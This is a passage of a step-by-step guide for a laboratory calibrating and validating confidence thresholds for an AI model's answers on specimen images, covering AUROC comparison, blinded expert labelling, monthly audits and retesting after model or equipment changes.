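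3. Compare ways of obtaining a confidence on the original 300 answers. Compute the AUROC, but also count the errors among the most confident answers, and do both separately for each instrument and class. The calculation takes minutes and catches confidences that are nearly constant or that fail on rare classes. The running cost depends on the method. In the measurements of Khanmohammadi and colleagues, token entropy added less than a millisecond per answer, while averaging over paraphrases took about ten times as long as answering. If users will read the confidence as a probability, fit Platt scaling on the same labels.

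4. Choose one threshold, and record it with the model version, the prompt and the image settings. Then run the model on new images from other specimens until it has 300 answers above the threshold, and have an expert label those images without seeing the answers. This takes five hours and catches a threshold that looked good by luck. With a tolerance of 5%, the threshold passes if at most eight answers are wrong, provided the images are close to independent. A second attempt needs new images and a stricter limit, because repeated attempts give luck more chances. If no threshold passes, a person has to check every answer.

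5. Audit 100 random accepted answers every month, again without showing them to the expert first. This takes less than two hours and catches gradual changes in the images, as well as updates that a company makes without changing the model's name. If the error rate is still 1%, five or more errors will turn up in about 0.3% of months. If it has risen to 10%, they will turn up in 98% of months, so five errors are a good reason to stop accepting answers.

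6. Repeat the fourth step whenever the scanner, stain, prompt or model version changes, at a cost of another five hours. A laboratory that moves from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra needs a new test even if the new model is more accurate, because the old threshold may accept a different share of its mistakes. Software that detects unfamiliar images can't replace this step. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, such detectors flagged every change but couldn't tell the harmless ones from those that ruined the guarantee. If the new test fails, the laboratory should also repeat the second and third steps, since the best source of confidence may have changed along with the threshold.
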